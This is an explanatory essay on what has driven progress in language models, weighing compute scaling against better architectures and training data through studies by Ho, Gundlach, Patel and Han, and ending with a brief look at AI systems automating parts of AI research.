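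The history of language models supports Brooks's point about hidden human work. OpenAI's use of Reddit votes and Google's rules for cleaning web pages both relied on human judgements about which text was worth learning from. Brooks was also right that universities would be priced out. But companies have kept paying for seven years, and their spending is still rising.

*Reflections On The Bitter Lesson* (2020) takes a third position, that most advances came from inventing structures that could use more computing, and that neither the ideas nor the computing were worth much alone. Basic recurrent networks, for example, remained far behind transformers at modelling language even with substantially more compute and data.

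Sutton called ever larger language models a dead end in September 2025, according to the newsletter article *The Bitter Return*, though many people have read his essay as a defence of them.

### How Sutskever changed his emphasis

Ilya Sutskever, who led research at OpenAI, has taken both sides. In February 2016 he told Elon Musk by email that nobody could build AI yet "because we lack key ideas". He said that powerful ideas came from top people, and that massive clusters were well worth having but less important. OpenAI published the emails in 2024.

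By June 2017 he was writing that "95% of progress comes from the ability to run big experiments quickly". He explained that a university could previously compete with Google because a large cluster let a laboratory run many experiments at once, which was not much of an advantage. But engineers could now use hundreds of GPUs for one experiment, he wrote, and that had changed the competition.

The 95% was a figure of speech, and Sutskever was asking for ten times as many GPUs. A month later he gave a more careful version. He wrote that breakthroughs had consistently come from models that took 7 to 10 days to train, because researchers lose track of longer experiments and use a bigger model if training takes less time. Hardware speed therefore limits what they can discover. He still thought several key ideas were missing, but expected researchers to find them once they had enough computing power,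 much as physicists need a large enough particle accelerator to make discoveries. He also wanted to increase OpenAI's staff from 55 to 200 by January 2020, because the number of "smart people trying out ideas" had become the bottleneck.

His rule about training times held up fairly well. BERT-large took four days to train, GPT-2 about a week, Megatron-LM nine days and GPT-3 fifteen, though GPT took a month. The number of chips rose from 64 for BERT-large to 10,000 for GPT-3, while training time changed much less. His forecasts were less reliable. For example, he expected robotics to be "completely solved" within three years.

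Sutskever left OpenAI and co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI), and by late 2025 his emphasis had changed again. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever*, he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He said companies had liked scaling because they knew that more data and computing would give them a better model, which made it a low-risk investment. He thought another hundredfold increase would make a difference but not transform everything, partly because the supply of text is finite. He therefore saw the field returning to research, "just with big computers".

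Sutskever argued that ideas need only modest computing, noting that AlexNet used two GPUs and that no experiment in the transformer paper used more than 64. Patel replied that the transformer became famous only after others had tested it with more and more compute, and Sutskever agreed. Sutskever had a commercial interest in his argument, as he had in 2017. His company, SSI, had raised $3 billion, much less than its largest competitors.

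The Decoder (2025) reported that he later clarified that scaling would continue to bring improvements, but "something important" would still be missing. His dates place GPT, BERT, GPT-2 and T5 in the age of research.

### Splitting progress between compute and methods

The usual way to compare methods is to ask how much compute each needs to reach the same result. If a new method needs a tenth as much as an old one, it has a compute-equivalent gain of 10. Multiplying this gain by the actual compute gives the effective compute, which is the amount the old method would have needed:

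effective compute = actual compute × compute-equivalent gain

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) used data from hundreds of published language models to estimate how much more efficient methods had become. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, summarise the result as a gain of about 22,000 times between 2012 and 2023, while training compute grew by about seven orders of magnitude. The two multiply to give effective compute, so their contributions can be compared on a logarithmic scale. Better methods contributed 4.3 orders of magnitude, so they account for about 38% of the growth in effective compute, and the increase in training compute accounts for the other 62%.

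That answer rests on weak data. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, wrote that published estimates of the yearly gain range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold. Researchers often don't know how much compute a model used, and few tests stay useful long enough to compare old models with new ones. Ho also assumed in one of his papers that every laboratory's methods were equally good at any given time. Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times too high.

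Ho's best guess is that the compute needed for a given ability now falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true factor is between 2 and 50. This estimate covers later training as well as pre-training. He found it hard to believe, because it would make DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released almost six years after GPT-2, about a million times as efficient, though the two models' designs are not very different.

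### What the transformer was worth

Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments to find the source of the 22,000-fold gain. They varied one component of a small modern transformer at a time, such as the optimiser or the way the model represents word order, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. Most of the changes cut the compute needed by a factor of less than 2. The separate gains, including the one from replacing the LSTM, multiplied to 21.7, but the full set of changes gave a gain of only 7.9 because their benefits overlapped.

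This left most of the 22,000 unexplained, so the researchers tested whether the gain depends on the amount of compute. They trained three types of model at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters, on text from C4. The first was an LSTM, the second a modern transformer, and the third a transformer in which they had reversed four improvements made since 2017. The final experiments took three days on eight V100 GPUs. For each type they fitted a curve

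L = 1.9 + A × C^(−α)

Here L is the loss, C is the training compute, and 1.9 is the estimated loss that no model could avoid. The exponent α shows how quickly the rest of the loss falls as compute grows.

| Model | α | Fall in avoidable loss with ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 | 14.3% |
| Older transformer | 0.089 | 18.5% |
| Modern transformer | 0.093 | 19.3% |

The two transformers improved with compute at almost the same rate, so the later changes saved a roughly constant share of the compute. The LSTM improved more slowly. When a modern transformer gets ten times as much compute, an LSTM needs about 24 times as much as before (10^(0.093/0.067)) to keep up, so the gap in compute widens about 2.4-fold. In the experiments, the transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold at one level of loss to 29-fold at a lower one.

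Gundlach and colleagues then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023. They added an estimate from other research for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their parameters for each token. They also calculated the compute that laboratories would have saved by switching from OpenAI's rule for dividing compute between parameters and text to the Chinchilla rule.

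| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the total, on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 × | 72% |
| OpenAI's rule to the Chinchilla rule | 3.7 × | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6 × | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 × | 100% |

The 72% is the transformer's share of the halvings in required compute. A 3,360-fold gain equals 11.7 halvings, and the transformer accounts for 8.5 of them. Ho and colleagues found a 22,000-fold gain, which is 6.5 times larger. Better text and inventions that nobody tested could account for the difference.

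If these figures are right, a single invention from 2017 contributed far more to progress than all the improvements made to it in the following six years. The T5 team's comparison of methods also suggests this, since most of the variations made little difference. Baidu's researchers found in 2017 that a network's design hardly affected how quickly it improved, but their language models were all recurrent.

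The extrapolation is the weak part because it extends about five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments, so a small error in the slope makes a big difference. When Gundlach and colleagues raised or lowered the difference between the LSTM's and the transformer's exponents by 25%, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860, even with the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP held fixed. Better settings might also have helped the LSTM, because few researchers have studied how to scale one up.

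The experiments may also have understated the transformer's advantage. They used sequences of only 128 tokens, and Kaplan and colleagues had found that LSTMs fall behind mainly later in a passage. The compute chosen for 2023 is also modest, at about 150 petaflop/s-days, less than Google used for T5 in 2019, so the transformer's advantage should be larger still for the biggest models.

### Why the two contributions don't add up separately

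Ho and colleagues could divide the credit between compute and better methods because they treated the gain from better methods as independent of compute. If that gain grows with compute, the division depends on the order in which the changes happen.

Suppose that switching from an LSTM to a transformer multiplies effective compute by 10 with a small compute budget and by 60 with a budget a hundred times larger, roughly the growth that Gundlach and colleagues measured. A laboratory that replaces a small LSTM with a large transformer then increases its effective compute 6,000-fold, whether it changes the architecture or the budget first.

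| Order of changes | Credit for the new design | Credit for more compute |
|---|---|---|
| New design first, then more compute | 10 × | 600 × |
| More compute first, then new design | 60 × | 100 × |

On a logarithmic scale, the new design gets 26% of the credit in one case and 47% in the other. Both answers are valid, because the extra factor of six exists only when the laboratory has both the design and the compute, and so can't be credited to either one alone.

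The same effect can make methods appear to improve when nobody has invented anything. Gundlach and colleagues imagined a laboratory that trains the same kind of mixture-of-experts model every year, using more compute each time. Its methods appear to get about 63% more efficient each year when compared with an LSTM, but remain twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer throughout.

This also favours large laboratories, which get more out of the same published design than small ones do. It makes the best ideas harder to recognise too, because an invention that matters greatly at large scale may look ordinary in a small experiment. The transformer was easy to spot because it beat other translation systems on a small budget. A design that overtakes its rivals only at a thousand times that budget might never be tested at that scale.

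### How much came from better text

*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) describes experiments on training data, which Gundlach and colleagues did not run. Patel and Han trained models with different combinations of published training recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. The oldest recipe was GPT-2's, and the oldest collection was OpenWebText, the public imitation of GPT-2's training text. The largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, about an eighth of the compute used for GPT.

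Patel and Han compared text collections using models' average score on ten fairly easy tests. They could not use loss because it depends on the text a model is predicting. By 2025 better text had cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes had cut it by a factor of 3.7.

Patel and Han measured a joint improvement of 1.57-fold a year, or 15-fold over six years. If the two savings were independent, they would multiply to 44-fold. As in the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, improvements that look large separately overlap when combined. The 15-fold figure is of the same order as the roughly 28-fold fall in the operations needed to match GPT-2 between 2019 and January 2026.

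Both figures start from GPT-2, so they leave out the gain from the transformer. Patel and Han also warn that clean text may help small models most, because they have little room to store useless text. Most of the collections were selected from Common Crawl, and there is a limit to how much researchers can filter a fixed archive.

Patel and Han think work on model design mattered mainly because it made larger runs possible, by keeping training stable and fitting models into memory. For example, BERT got worse as it was made larger until Nvidia changed its layers. A count of operations saved does not include this benefit.

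Better training text is hard to classify as either scale or a new idea. Someone has to work out how to select it, which is the kind of human work Brooks described. But for some newer collections, researchers train a program to predict which pages will improve a model, and this is closer to what Sutton recommended.

### Four signs of an industrial process

Even if scale and ideas cannot be separated, progress may have become more like manufacturing than individual discovery. An industrial process should have predictable returns and a division of labour, be limited mainly by capital, and not depend on particular people.

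Scaling up pre-training lowers loss predictably, as GPT-3's position close to the scaling curve showed, but its effect on particular abilities is not predictable. Patel told Sutskever that he knew of no comparably clean relationship for reinforcement learning, which companies now use heavily after pre-training.

**Division of labour.** The number of authors on a paper is a rough guide to this.

| Paper | Year | Authors |
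|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 8 |
| GPT | 2018 | 4 |
| BERT | 2018 | 4 |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 6 |
| T5 | 2019 | 9 |
| OpenAI's scaling laws | 2020 | 10 |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 31 |
| Chinchilla | 2022 | 22 |

The number of authors jumped with GPT-3. Small teams built the models of 2018 and 2019, and even T5, with 11 billion parameters, had only nine authors. But author lists depend on custom. The GPT-2 paper thanks more than eight Google employees who are not among its authors, and none of these papers lists the people who designed the chips or ran the data centres. A longer list may also mean only that a laboratory has started to credit more of its contributors.

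Compute grew much faster than team size. GPT-3 had about eight times as many authors as GPT and used 3,800 times as much compute, so compute per author rose almost 500-fold.

A lack of money did not hold back the models of 2018, but by the mid-2020s it had become a limit. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* puts OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to all computing in 2026, including running its models for customers.

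Only about a tenth of the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on computing for research and development in 2024 went to final training runs. According to Epoch AI, the rest paid for tests of how methods scale, generating artificial training text, basic research and other development. This split suggests that OpenAI was still working out what to build. But that search now takes billions of dollars, so good ideas no longer free a laboratory from needing capital.

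The evidence on whether individual researchers were replaceable is mixed. Between January and October 2018, four separate groups published ULMFiT, ELMo, GPT and BERT, all of which pre-trained a language model on unlabelled text. If any one group had given up, another would probably have reached a similar result soon. Two master's students also reproduced GPT-2 within months, once they had working code and borrowed chips.

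On the other hand, several researchers worked on more than one of these projects. Alec Radford was the first author of the GPT and GPT-2 papers and a co-author of the scaling laws and GPT-3. Four of GPT-2's six authors also worked on the scaling laws. Noam Shazeer helped design the transformer and T5, and in 2020 he alone wrote a paper on a change to the transformer's layers that Gundlach and colleagues use in their modern version. Sharan Narang worked on Baidu's scaling study before T5 at Google, and Mostofa Patwary worked on it before Megatron-LM at Nvidia. Their careers suggest that part of the knowledge moved between companies with the people who had it. This doesn't prove that these researchers were irreplaceable, since people who do well on one large project are more likely to get the machines for the next.

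By these signs, the large models of 2018 and 2019 were not yet products of an industrial process. Small teams built them, usually with modest budgets, and nobody could yet predict their results. GPT-3 came much closer to being an industrial product. Even now, companies can plan the final training run far better than the research that precedes it.

### Research done by AI systems

If AI systems could also do the research, the supply of ideas would depend on computing. In 2026 they were already doing some of it. Andrej Karpathy and Prime Intellect, for example, used agents to speed up the training of small models. Prime Intellect's agents were better at adjusting settings and combining known methods than at finding new ideas.

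Agents with these strengths could still achieve a lot if most progress comes from better text and many small adjustments. Patel and Han relay researcher Ryan Greenblatt's point that an automated researcher could make many of the past improvements in training text by trial and error. It would filter the text in different ways, train a small model on each version and keep the text that produced the best model. Inventing a successor to the transformer may be much harder to automate this way, and Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the gain to changes of that kind.

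Some researchers expect AI systems to improve themselves faster and faster, even without more chips. In a common model, r is the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles when total research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, because each improvement adds more research capacity than the next one needs, and slows down if r is below 1. Ho reports that estimates of r fall on both sides of 1 and are very uncertain.

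Ho thinks some of these estimates are too low, because they assume that software improves only threefold a year. A faster rate would make rapid self-improvement more likely. But the models also assume that software can improve without more training compute. If the most valuable methods work well only at large scale, automated researchers would have to wait for bigger training runs to use them, and perhaps to discover them. Ho considers the evidence for this bottleneck suggestive but shaky, since it depends heavily on the extrapolation from small LSTMs. He also sees plausible ways for automated researchers to avoid it.
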